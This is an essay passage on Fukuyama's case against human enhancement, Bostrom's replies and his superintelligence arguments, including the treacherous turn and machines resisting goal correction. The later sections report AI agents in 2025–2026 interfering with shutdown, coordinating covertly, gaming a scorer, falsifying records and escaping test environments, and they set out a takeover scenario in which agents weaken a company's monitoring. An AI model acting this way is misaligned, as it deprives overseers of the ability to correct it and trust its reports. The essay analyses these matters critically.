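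The review identifies a real tension, because the argument from equality assumes that enhancements work and the package argument suggests that they won't. Fukuyama could answer that an enhancement might have the effect its buyers wanted but also do harm that nobody had measured. Parents might buy a treatment that raised their children's exam results, and discover thirty years later that the children, who would by then be running the country, found it hard to stay loyal to anyone.

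### Therapy and enhancement

In *Notes on ‘Our Posthuman Future’, by Francis Fukuyama*, the podcaster Joseph Walker says the book covers four developments: better knowledge of how genes affect behaviour and intelligence, drugs that act on the mind, longer lives, and genetic engineering. Genetic engineering worries Fukuyama most. His remedy is regulation. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), a talk about the book, he says we should steer technology towards clearly therapeutic aims and away from redesigning human beings.

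CBHD's *A Review of the Book Our Posthuman Future* notes that Fukuyama wants government institutions to evaluate and regulate new biotechnology. He would ban reproductive cloning outright. For most other techniques, he wants an agency with wider powers than the American Food and Drug Administration, which judges whether a treatment is safe and effective but has no mandate to consider its effects on society.

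Fukuyama argues that regulators already draw a line between therapy and enhancement, in response to the common criticism that nobody can draw it clearly. Doctors may prescribe Ritalin to a child with an attention disorder, for example, but not to a healthy student who wants to study all night.

The line between therapy and enhancement does move, though. Two boys might both grow to 160 centimetres, one because his body makes too little growth hormone and the other because his parents are short. Treating the first is therapy, while treating the second looks like enhancement, although they will be the same height and other children will tease them equally. In 2003, a year after Fukuyama's book appeared, American regulators approved growth hormone for very short children who had no known deficiency.

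This example also shows that Fukuyama's rule doesn't fit his argument very well. Giving the second boy hormones would make him more like everyone else, so it would reduce inequality even though it would be an enhancement. A cure for age-related memory loss that only billionaires could buy would be therapy, but it would increase inequality. If equality is what matters, regulators should ask how much a treatment would widen the gap between people, and who could get it.

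### From genes to machines

Fukuyama aimed his argument at biotechnology and did not regard computers as a similar threat. In the preface to *Our Posthuman Future*, he describes the information revolution as "quite conducive to the spread of liberal democracy" (quoted in Cromartie, 2002).

The book discusses Kurzweil's and Moravec's expectation that sufficiently complex machines will become conscious. Fukuyama thinks it would matter a great deal if they were right, because it would prove that people are only complicated machines that could be made from silicon as easily as from neurons. He suspects that computers will come very close to human intelligence, but he can't see how they would acquire emotions, since nobody understands what emotions are or how they came to exist in living things.

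He uses Mr Spock from *Star Trek* to illustrate what would be missing. If Spock really had no feelings, we would see him as a psychopath. We might accept his help, but we wouldn't feel grateful for it or guilty about betraying him. An intelligent machine without emotions would therefore lack Factor X, however well it reasoned.

The argument's weak point is inferring that machines are unlikely to have emotions because we don't understand what produces them. Nobody in 1850 understood how parents passed traits to their children, but parents passed them on anyway. If nobody knows what produces emotions, engineers might produce them by accident, and it would be hard to tell whether they had.

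The 2004 essay discusses drugs, prenatal screening and gene therapy. Fukuyama doesn't apply its argument to machine intelligence there, so doing so is an inference, and it is most plausible for Kurzweil's merger. Suppose that by 2045 half the adults in a country have connected their brains to data centres. They obey the law and wish everyone else well. Within a few years they hold every judgeship and almost every seat in parliament, because even unconnected voters prefer the more competent candidate. Then someone proposes counting votes on technical questions only if the voter can follow the debate. The unconnected half would lose part of their vote, even though nobody wished them harm and no machine had disobeyed an order.

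The inference is weaker for machines that humans haven't merged with. These machines don't alter human nature, so the second premise doesn't apply to them. They might still claim rights, but a society could accept or refuse those claims without changing what humans owe one another.

Moravec's plan for retirement on Earth would protect ordinary humans by taking the vote away from anyone who became a machine. That might work, but it would mean abandoning equal rights.

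### Bostrom on posthuman dignity

Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) replies that dignity can mean either moral status, especially the right to a basic level of respect, or excellence, the quality of being worthy or noble. He argues that posthumans could have dignity in both senses.

Bostrom thinks Fukuyama treats moral respect as if there were a fixed amount of it, so that giving it to new kinds of people would mean taking it from someone else. But Western societies extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people without taking it away from anybody else. Bostrom thinks they could extend it again to posthumans, whether "flesh or silicon". In his view, dignity depends on what we are and what we could become, not on our ancestry or species.

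These precedents offer limited reassurance because the groups that gained rights were just as capable as those who already had them, so each extension corrected a factual mistake. Enhanced people would really be more capable, and equal rights would depend on whether they continued to respect people who were less so. A closer precedent is the treatment of people with severe intellectual disabilities. Many countries now protect their rights, but within living memory several of these countries locked such people in institutions and sterilised them.

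Bostrom also replies that societies already cope with large differences in ability. Laws protect weak and sick people from strong and gifted ones, and these laws don't depend on everyone having equal capacities. The tallest 90 per cent of the population could, in principle, enslave the shortest tenth, but they don't. He doubts that enhancement would produce two separate species. He expects a continuous range of people with different modifications, which would overlap with the range of unmodified people.

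But existing differences in ability are too small to put anyone beyond the reach of the law, which is part of the reason that laws work. The strongest man in a village still has to sleep, and three ordinary neighbours can overpower him while he is awake. Bostrom accepts that things would be different if a single being, or a small group, could take over the planet. He suggests that superintelligent machines might raise this concern "perhaps in a few decades", and that their creators would have to make a strong case that launching them was safer than the alternative. His reassurance therefore covers only modest enhancements, and he later wrote a book about superintelligent machines.

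Dignity in the sense of excellence is an easier case for Bostrom. Critics of enhancement often cite Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose contented inhabitants have little dignity of this kind. Bostrom points out that they aren't posthuman, because their rulers have deliberately stunted their minds. He adds that a hunter-gatherer might already regard us as posthuman because we read and write, drive cars and live far longer, yet none of this has made us unworthy of respect. Some people might use enhancement to degrade themselves, but some people live unworthy lives now, and a liberal society tries education and persuasion before it considers a ban.

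### The reversal test

A year later, in *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that much of the opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one of which had a much more reliable supply. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the customers with the reliable supply chose to keep it, and fewer than 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with the less reliable supply, 58 per cent chose to keep it, and fewer than 6 per cent chose the other group's service.

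Their test applies to anything that can go up or down by degrees. If someone thinks that raising it would be bad overall, and that lowering it would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. That would be a coincidence, so they should explain it. If they can't, we have reason to suspect bias.

Suppose average intelligence is 100 on some scale. A poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply, and the mild brain damage it causes will lower the average to 95 unless somebody acts. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that adds five points for life, so everyone takes it and the average stays at 100. Years later the poison begins to disappear by itself. As people gradually recover, the average will rise to 105. Should the government put the poison back to keep the average at 100?

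Almost everyone would say no. By saying no, they accept that a population at 105 is better than one at 100. The population would also have been at 105 if everyone had taken the therapy and there had never been any poison. Bostrom and Ord call this the double reversal test. They argue that anyone who would leave the water alone has a strong reason to support the therapy even without the poison.

An opponent can still argue, for example, that the present level is best because evolution has already produced the right balance. Fukuyama calls humans "miraculously complex products of a long evolutionary process". Bostrom and Ord reply that the balance suited a different world. A taste for sugar helped people who were often short of food, but it harms people who have plenty. Evolution also favours traits that help us reproduce, which may include cruelty and cheating, whether or not they make our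 lives go well.

Fukuyama's main worry, however, is not enhanced intelligence that everyone receives. Bostrom and Ord also consider an enhancement that only wealthy people can afford. They ask whether the world would be better if the wealthy had slight brain damage, since this would reduce inequality. Anyone who says no must think the loss of ability would outweigh the gain in equality, and should then explain why a small increase in ability wouldn't outweigh a small loss of equality.

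That works for small changes, but a simple model shows why it may fail for large ones. Let *g* be the lead, in points, that the enhanced have over everyone else. Suppose that society gains *g* units of benefit from their extra ability, in the form of better medicines and so on, and that the harm from inequality grows with the square of the lead:

net benefit = g − g²/40

| Lead of the enhanced | Net benefit |
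|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 7.5 |
| 15 | 9.4 |
| 20 | 10 |
| 40 | 0 |
| 60 | −30 |

If the lead is 10 today, the reversal test gives the right answer, because cutting the lead to 5 would make things worse and raising it to 15 would make them better. But a lead of 60 would be a disaster, and somebody who tested only small steps from 10 would miss this. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how quickly the real harm grows. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a note that the test gives a less definite verdict when the change is very large. Kurzweil's merger would be such a change, since it would multiply a mind's capacity by thousands.

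Another of their notes gives Fukuyama a way to pass the test. If someone is now at the average level of welfare, a change in either direction makes society less equal, so their present level is the best one for equality. Likewise, if all citizens have the same legal rights, any change in one person's rights makes citizens less equal, so it isn't biased to prefer the present arrangement. Steve Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they missed a way for defenders of the status quo to meet the burden of proof.

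### Would enhanced people have a higher moral status?

Bostrom argues that posthumans could have the same moral status as humans. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan asks whether they might have a higher one. He thinks moral status has a threshold, and everybody above it has the same status. To be above it, a being must be able to give reasons for what it does and respond to the reasons others give. The right to vote works similarly, since a professor of economics and an eighteen-year-old each have one vote, even though the professor may understand the budget much better.

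On this account, the third premise of Fukuyama's argument is false. Equal rights require only that everyone passes the threshold, not that people share an essence, and enhancing some people wouldn't push anyone else below the threshold.

One objection is that enhanced beings might see us as we see dogs. A trained dog is slightly accountable for its behaviour, since it knows not to bite visitors, but we don't treat it as our equal. People with enormous memories who were always fair when fairness mattered, and who almost never gave in to temptation, might find us only slightly accountable compared with them. They might then set a new threshold for equal status that we would not meet.

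Buchanan (2011), in *Still unconvinced, but still tentative*, answers the philosopher David DeGrazia, who had argued that beings with a higher moral status than ours are possible. Buchanan says that such beings would be more morally admirable than we are, but would not have a higher status. He says that even the cleverest dog can't be accountable for reasons. He also presents DeGrazia with a dilemma. If status rises with ability, then the more reasonable of any two people already has the higher status. If there is a second threshold instead, DeGrazia should be able to say where it is, and he can't.

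Buchanan's reply is strong, but it is open to a similar challenge. He sets the threshold where it includes humans and excludes every other animal we know of, and humans may find that position convincing because it favors them.

In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Agar (2012) argues that beings with a higher moral status than persons are possible, and that we should avoid any action that risks creating them. His conclusion is close to Fukuyama's but doesn't rely on a human essence. Jesse Gray, by contrast, argues that radically enhanced beings would have a lower moral status than ours.

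Even if Buchanan is right about status, equal status may protect people less than it seems to. Gray reports that Buchanan himself worries that radically enhanced people would have stronger interests than ordinary people. Suppose an ambulance can reach only one of two injured women, both aged forty. One can expect to live another 40 years, and the other, who is enhanced, another 4,000. A dispatcher who thinks they have equal status might still save the enhanced woman because she would lose a hundred times as many years. If hospitals followed the same reasoning, they would choose enhanced patients over ordinary ones whenever they could not save both, without denying that the two had equal status.

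People can also have rights without being able to rely on them. Buchanan describes what enhanced people would owe the rest of us, whereas Fukuyama asks what rights they would claim. Enslaved people in the United States had the same moral status as their owners, but in 1857 the Supreme Court ruled that black Americans could not be citizens. Those judges had no real difference in ability to cite. Future judges might, though they might also be less prejudiced.

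Fukuyama's argument does not prove that enhancement would destroy the basis of equal rights, because those rights may have another basis. It is still useful as a political warning, because people find equality easier to believe in when nobody is vastly more capable than everybody else. The warning becomes more serious as the gap in capability grows, so it applies more strongly to Kurzweil's merger than to the gene therapies Fukuyama had in mind.

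### Fukuyama on AI in 2025 and 2026

Fukuyama said little about AI for most of his career, as Joseph Walker notes in *AGI and the Recommencement of History*, his long interview with him. In October 2025 Fukuyama published a sceptical column, *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, on the claim that superintelligent AI could raise economic growth in advanced countries from 2 or 3 per cent a year to 10, 15 or even 20. He says he can't judge whether such AI is possible, but assumes for the sake of argument that it is. He still expects growth to fall well short of these figures, because he thinks it is held back by factors other than a lack of intelligence.

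Part of the problem is material. Fukuyama thinks the planet couldn't support eight billion people at an American standard of living, and that at 10 per cent growth the biggest economies would soon run out of land, water and energy. An economy that grows at 10 per cent a year becomes 117 times as large in fifty years, compared with about 3.4 times at 2.5 per cent. The faster growth would be impossible if each unit of output always used the same amount of material. But people can produce more value from the same material, as when they write better software or find a better drug, so these limits are less strict than he suggests.

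He also argues that inventors have to build things, watch them fail and try again, and that even a superintelligence could not replace this with simulation. This claim is too strong, because car makers already simulate thousands of crashes and then destroy far fewer real cars. But as long as some physical tests remain, the whole process is limited by how fast they can be done.

His best example is clean water. An engineer at a leading AI company had suggested that AI would soon be able to provide it to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that everybody already knows what a good water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more, unionised workers fear for their jobs, businesses don't want the street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices. An AI might understand these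 obstacles, but Fukuyama thinks it would have no way to overcome them.

Suppose a new system takes ten years, with one spent on design and nine on arguing, borrowing money and digging. A machine that produced a perfect design in a second would shorten the project by only 10 per cent. To save more time, it would have to speed up the other work, by operating digging machines or persuading the residents. Fukuyama assumes that it couldn't, but a superintelligence, by Bostrom's definition, would also far exceed people at persuasion and negotiation. We might not want it to succeed, because the residents' power to refuse to pay makes the city a democracy, even though it is an obstacle to growth.

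The column is about growth, so it doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. But in it Fukuyama writes that clever people in Silicon Valley overestimate the importance of intelligence, and that a good and successful human being needs many other abilities. This fits his idea that Factor X is a combination of qualities. But if intelligence matters less than people think, those who enhance only their intelligence will gain a smaller advantage, and equality will be in less danger than he feared in 2004.

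Fukuyama now also sees a danger in relying on technology companies. *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama*, his 2026 conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, covers why building things by hand is an antidote to dependence on big tech, and whether AI will erode practical skills that future generations will need to survive. This is closer to Kaczynski's argument about dependence than to anything in *Our Posthuman Future*, since people could lose their skills without any change in human nature.

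Working with your hands is a limited remedy, though. A woman who builds her own furniture maintains her skills, but she can't keep her bank's staff in practice, and she still depends on whichever company's AI runs her bank and her hospital.

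## Bostrom: superintelligence could destroy humanity without malice

Fukuyama fears what people might do to their own nature, and he thinks Silicon Valley overestimates the importance of intelligence. Bostrom wants people to be free to change their nature and worries about intelligence instead. He argues that a superintelligent machine could kill everyone while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with people, even if it didn't hate us or want power for its own sake.

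### Why a transhumanist worries about extinction

The warnings come from the same values that Bostrom defends in *Transhumanist Values*. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He calls sudden extinction a "bang". But he thinks our potential includes becoming posthuman, so he also counts outcomes in which people survive. In a "crunch", humans live on but never become posthuman. In a "shriek", they become posthuman, but only in a very narrow form, perhaps because one person imposes their preferences on the world. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly loses everything of value.

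Suppose a world government bans enhancement forever, and its citizens live contentedly to the age of eighty for the next million years. Fukuyama might consider that a success, but by Bostrom's definition it is an existential disaster. Joy's relinquishment could lead to the same disaster if it became broad and permanent. A reader who doesn't want to become posthuman can still accept what Bostrom says about bangs.

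Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we may be living in third, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He thought it would be misguided to put the total risk of existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he called this a subjective opinion, showed no calculation and set no time limit.

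At this stage he wanted superintelligence early. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argues that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it, so we will have to take that gamble at some point. Once it exists, it could protect us from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, we face both dangers. Suppose the risk from nanotechnology is 10 per cent and the risk from superintelligence is 20 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, our chance of surviving both is

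0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent.

If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, our chance of survival is 80 per cent. Bostrom concluded that we should build it "with great care, as soon as possible". But care takes time, and if hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence to 30 per cent, our chance falls to 70 per cent and we would have done better to wait. He returned to the question of timing in 2026.

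His later writing emphasizes the danger more. Bostrom (2009) wrote that superintelligent machines could determine the future of humanity "and whether we shall have one". In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that existential catastrophe was a plausible default outcome of building such a machine.

### The paperclip machine

Bostrom's best-known example comes from the 2003 paper. A well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence, and it ends up with the single goal of making paperclips. It turns the Earth into paperclip factories and then starts on the rest of space. The example is deliberately silly, because Bostrom thinks that almost any goal that leaves people out could have the same result. He developed the argument behind it over the next decade, and it has four steps:

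1. Orthogonality: a machine can combine great intelligence with almost any final goal.
2. Instrumental convergence: almost any final goal gives the machine reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.
3. Decisive advantage: if its intelligence grows fast enough, nobody will be able to stop it.
4. The limits of testing: good behaviour while the machine is weak doesn't show how it will behave when it is strong.

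A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), notes that Bostrom's 2014 book never seems to define the term, but he takes it to mean a goal that everything else the agent does is meant to serve. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom compares intelligence and final goals to the two axes of a graph and argues that a possible mind could be at almost any point on it. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. The paperclip machine could therefore understand ethics as well as any philosopher and use this knowledge only to predict who would object to a bigger factory.

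Orthogonality is a modest claim because it concerns only which minds are possible. Bostrom adds in a note that it may be hard in practice to give a machine the goal we want. He thinks it would be easier to build a machine with the goal of counting grains of sand than one with human values.

An agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it still exists, still has the goal, and has more intelligence, better technology and more resources. Bostrom expects many kinds of intelligent agent to seek these five things. Suppose the company that owns the paperclip machine decides to switch to staples. The machine predicts that the world will contain fewer paperclips if the engineers rewrite its goal, so it has a reason to stop them, even if it doesn't fear death. It also has a reason to buy more computers, then more iron ore, and eventually to take anything made of useful matter. In another note,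 Bostrom points out that people might threaten such a machine and that they "certainly constitute physical resources".

The company might ask for fewer paperclips. Bostrom considers a machine whose only goal is to make 32. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that all 32 meet the specification, so it checks them. If it is then 99.9 per cent sure, another check might make it 99.99 per cent sure. Because it has no other goal, it would keep checking and gather more resources to do so. This wouldn't happen if checking meant giving up something else it valued, or if it stopped when it was sure enough. The danger therefore depends heavily on the machine trying to maximise something without limit, which very few people do.

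A machine that tended to keep its goals would keep good ones as well as bad ones. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom remarks that a friend who tries to turn himself into someone who wants to hurt you is not your friend. A superintelligence made to care about people would likewise try to go on caring about them, but if its developers gave it the wrong goals by mistake, it would resist correction just as firmly.

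So far the machine has only a motive. A paperclip machine about as capable as a good factory manager would buy its ore and obey the police, because it would lose any fight. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the change from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. Suppose that a rival company is one month behind. If the leading machine's ability doubles every year, it is only 6 per cent ahead of its rival. If it doubles every day, it is ahead by

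2^30 ≈ 1 billion times.

A machine with a lead like that might design weapons that nobody could defend against. Bostrom thinks the first superintelligence could become a singleton, his term for an agent with no serious rivals. Like Vinge, he doubts that confining such a machine would work.

The company would presumably test the machine first. While the machine is confined to one factory, the best way to make paperclips is to do what the owners want, so it passes every test. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom warns that if the machine later expects to make more paperclips by destroying humanity, its behaviour will "instantly take a sinister turn". The 2014 book develops this into the "treacherous turn". A sufficiently intelligent machine would know that people will shut it down if they discover its goal, so it has a reason to hide the goal until they can no longer stop it.

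This makes a successful test less informative than it seems. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that the machine has a dangerous goal. If a dangerous machine would pass the test as reliably as a safe one, a pass leaves the chance at 10 per cent. If the test catches half of all dangerous machines and passes every safe one, a pass lowers the chance to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3 per cent.

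Running the same test a hundred times wouldn't help much, because a machine that could fool it once could probably fool it again.

I. J. Good had said that the last invention would have to be docile, and these four steps explain why it might not be. The decisive advantage matters most. Orthogonality only makes a dangerous machine possible. Instrumental convergence gives it a motive, but a shoe company also has a motive to gather resources and avoid closure, and courts, customers and competitors limit what it can do. When a test fails to reveal a fault, people can usually repair the machine after the accident. All of these protections depend on nobody being able to overpower everyone else. Many machines might also gain that much power together over decades, without a sudden leap in intelligence, as people handed over more and more decisions. Kaczynski expected people to lose control this way.

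The four steps don't show how likely developers are to get the goal wrong. Bostrom had in mind programmers who write the goal explicitly and could leave something out. Companies now train AI models on enormous amounts of human writing and then reward the behaviour they like. This training gives the models a great deal of information about what people value. But the paperclip machine would have this information too, and it would make the machine better at pretending to share human values.

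### How competition could empty the world of minds

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how catastrophe could still occur if nobody builds a paperclip machine and people follow Kurzweil's advice to become machines. He doesn't predict that it will. He mainly wants to show that we can't rely on evolution to keep producing better forms of life.

Bostrom begins with a population of uploads who compete for work. One of them finds that she can rent a program that does arithmetic better than she does, so she stops doing her own. Then she rents a program that writes her letters, and another that makes decisions about her personal life. Uploads who insist on doing these things themselves may enjoy it, but they earn less and lose ground to those who don't. Eventually, the economy might consist of specialised programs trading with one another, none of them conscious. Bostrom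 calls this "an uninhabited society", even though it might be richer and more technically advanced than any before it.

Bostrom's defence of posthuman dignity also covers minds made of silicon. He thinks this world is worthless because nobody in it has any experiences. Nina doesn't die on any particular day, and she has a good reason to rent each program. Deciding when she stopped existing raises the same difficulty as Kurzweil's neurons. But where we draw the line matters less here, because at the end nobody is left who could claim to be her.

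In Bostrom's other scenario, the uploads stay conscious but do nothing except dull, repetitive work. People enjoy jokes, games, music and friendship because the tendencies behind them helped our ancestors to survive and have children, but those tendencies might not help an upload. One reply is that these activities will survive because they are hard-to-fake signs of ability, as a peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy. Bostrom doubts this because uploads could reproduce by copying themselves, so they would have no mates to attract. An auditor could also inspect an upload's abilities directly, just as a bank already learns more from a customer's accounts than from his expensive watch.

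Uploads who keep time for leisure might lose the competition without declining in number. Suppose they start as 99 per cent of the population and grow by 50 per cent a year, while those who only work start as 1 per cent and double in number every year.

| Year | Growth of the leisured since the start | Their share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 16 | 657 times | 50% |
| 32 | 431,000 times | 1% |

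After 32 years there are far more leisured uploads than at the start, but they own only a small share of the world's wealth if wealth is proportional to population. Bostrom would still consider this a disaster if the others used up resources that could have supported good lives. He also doubts that the leisured uploads would keep what they had, because their powerful neighbours could rob them or change the law.

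His remedy is to tax the kind of outsourcing that Nina did and to subsidise minds that keep their inner lives. No country could do this alone, since neighbours without the tax would outgrow it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a power without rivals, could do it. This might be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or a friendly superintelligence. But the paperclip machine would also be a singleton, so to prevent a whimper, people would have to create the kind of power that makes a badly chosen goal so dangerous. In 2002 Bostrom himself listed a misguided world government as a possible cause of a crunch.

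Human origins are no guarantee of safety either. *Existential Risks* describes an upload who enhances itself before anyone else can and then stops others from following. This upload began as a person, with human memories and values, and the outcome is still one of Bostrom's shrieks. Merging with machines would therefore not remove the danger if one person merged much faster than everyone else. (He has separate doubts about whether brain implants would work well enough.)

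### Objections to growth, goals and motives

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea of explosive growth in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Kurzweil's equations assume that improvements don't get harder to find, but Thorstad argues that they do. Economists estimate that keeping up the pace of Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Like Fukuyama, Thorstad expects slow physical work to hold back overall progress. He adds that huge increases in computing power often bring only modest gains in performance.

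Bostrom's 2014 book gives a simple formula that helps to locate the disagreement:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. Suppose the machine does all the work itself and its effort is proportional to its ability. Its ability then doubles at regular intervals if recalcitrance stays constant, but grows by a fixed amount each year if recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around human level, but Thorstad thinks there is little evidence for this and a good deal against it.

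A defender of Bostrom can reply that the need for 18 times as many researchers matters less when researchers are programs that anyone can copy. But each copy needs a chip, so this reply works only until the chips run out and somebody has to build more factories. A better reply is that a machine might not need an enormous lead. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men, though disease and local allies greatly helped the later conquest. Thorstad's objection makes a takeover within days much less likely, but it doesn't rule out slower routes to power.

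Müller and Cannon (2021) challenge orthogonality in a different way, arguing that the standard case for existential risk relies on two meanings of intelligence. The expectation that machines will surpass humans in every domain assumes general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about goals and change them. But the claim that intelligence is compatible with any goal assumes purely instrumental intelligence, which takes its goal as given. A paperclip machine with general intelligence can consider whether paperclips are worth making, while one with only instrumental intelligence may never become superintelligent. Müller and Cannon still think a badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

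Bostrom had already considered a similar objection. He defines intelligence as instrumental skill and accepts that a fully rational agent might need something more. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. This preference may well be irrational, but he could plan his life around it with great skill. Likewise, even if moral truths move everyone who fully understands them, a machine could lack whatever it takes to understand them fully and still be very good at achieving its goals.

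I think this reply is stronger than the objection. A historian can understand why medieval crusaders wanted to take Jerusalem without wanting to take it herself. Similarly, a machine could examine its goal, conclude that humans find it absurd, and keep pursuing it. To reject the goal, it would need another value to judge it by, and a machine that cared only about paperclips would have none. Müller and Cannon's objection is more persuasive against machines with many competing goals, which could use one goal to criticise another. Danaher notes that Bostrom relies on the possibility of final goals that are stable and overwhelming. Human goals are usually neither, and the goals of today's AI models may not be either.

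J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test instrumental convergence in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagines an agent whose basic desires are chosen at random and asks which choices become more likely. He finds that the agent will tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and keep more choices open, but he doesn't find a general tendency towards the rest of Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources. He concludes that the tendencies he does find give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence will probably lead to catastrophe.

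Suppose a machine can go through a left-hand door to one outcome, or through a right-hand door to a choice of three others. If it ranks the four outcomes at random, the top-ranked one is behind the right-hand door three times out of four. Such machines therefore tend to keep their choices open, but one in four would still go left. Gaining resources may keep more choices open, but not always, because a machine that seized a power station might have to spend the next ten years defending it.

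Bostrom could answer that a superintelligence would have far more than three outcomes to choose from, so the tendency could be much stronger. He could add that a machine that cares about the future leaves less to chance by staying switched on. But nobody chooses a machine's desires at random. Training might produce goals much safer than the average possible goal, or goals that happen to favour resources and control, and we can't tell which from Gallow's calculation. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal. Buying a lottery ticket promotes the goal of being rich in the sense that it makes wealth slightly more likely, but very few people who want to be rich have much reason to buy one.

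### AI agents in 2025 and 2026

For years nobody could test these claims on real machines. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave AI models a series of maths problems, warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished, and told them to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 interfered in 7 of 100 runs. Instrumental convergence predicts this, since a model can't finish the problems once it is off. But o3 may have interfered because its training rewarded finishing tasks more than following instructions.

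Misbehaviour of this kind has also appeared outside experiments designed to look for it. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. Some agents escaped from test environments, and some made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

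The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined the attack, seemingly mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators found that some agents recognised that this was outside their task but joined in anyway. One refused because it judged the activity malicious, as readers noted in a LessWrong discussion of the report.

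This is good evidence that agents can pursue goals their developers didn't intend. OpenAI wanted to know how well the agents could hack the assigned targets, but the agents tried to get a passing score by other means. They already had a shortcut to the answers, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. They went to great lengths to defeat this check, although as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put it in place.

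The incident only partly supports instrumental convergence. The agents sought information and allies, which would help with many goals. But some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which looks like the opposite of self-preservation. Bostrom allowed for this in 2012, when he wrote that software agents, which can make exact copies of themselves, might care less about the survival of any one copy than about the survival of their goals. This behavior fits that idea, though the agents might also have been imitating the teamwork in the human writing they were trained on.

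The case for distrusting tests is stronger. The agents studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and investigators found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records they checked. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but people rely on the same records to find out what agents have done. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents could easily have been sneakier if they had focused on human investigators.

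One of her readers doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, suggesting that the system may have just been trying very hard to complete its task and hid information because that helped. That may be true, and it is consistent with Bostrom's argument, because his paperclip machine does the same. The explanation does matter for prevention, since developers might reduce this behaviour by no longer rewarding systems for succeeding by any means necessary.

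The investigation had serious limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* (2026) reports that the company set the terms and restricted them to one week of a two-month episode. The records were so long that the investigators needed AI models to read them, including one that had taken part in the episode. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their admission that they might not have noticed if this model had lied. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. The investigators also had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, so the broad facts are probably right, but their account of the agents' motives is less certain.

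The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to achieve a narrow goal, passing a test, and the investigators describe no attempt to gather resources without limit or to harm people. The agents were also not superintelligent. They were far from having a decisive advantage, because their activity declined after many of their runs ended, and OpenAI could still study them, change its safeguards and pause its training.

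Cotra draws a more worrying conclusion. She writes that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is describing how far the agents' behaviour has moved, not giving a takeover a 50 per cent chance. She thinks that within six months AI agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until they controlled the development of later AI, on which governments and armies might by then depend.

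In her scenario, the agents would gain a decisive advantage gradually and as a group, so it doesn't require the sudden leap that Thorstad doubts. But people would have to keep giving the agents computers and authority for a long time without discovering what they are doing. The July agents reached Hugging Face after two months in which, according to The Indian Express, nobody realised what they were doing. Taking over an AI company would probably take much longer, and the agents would have to stay hidden from people who now know what to look for.

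## Can merging with AI protect humans from it?

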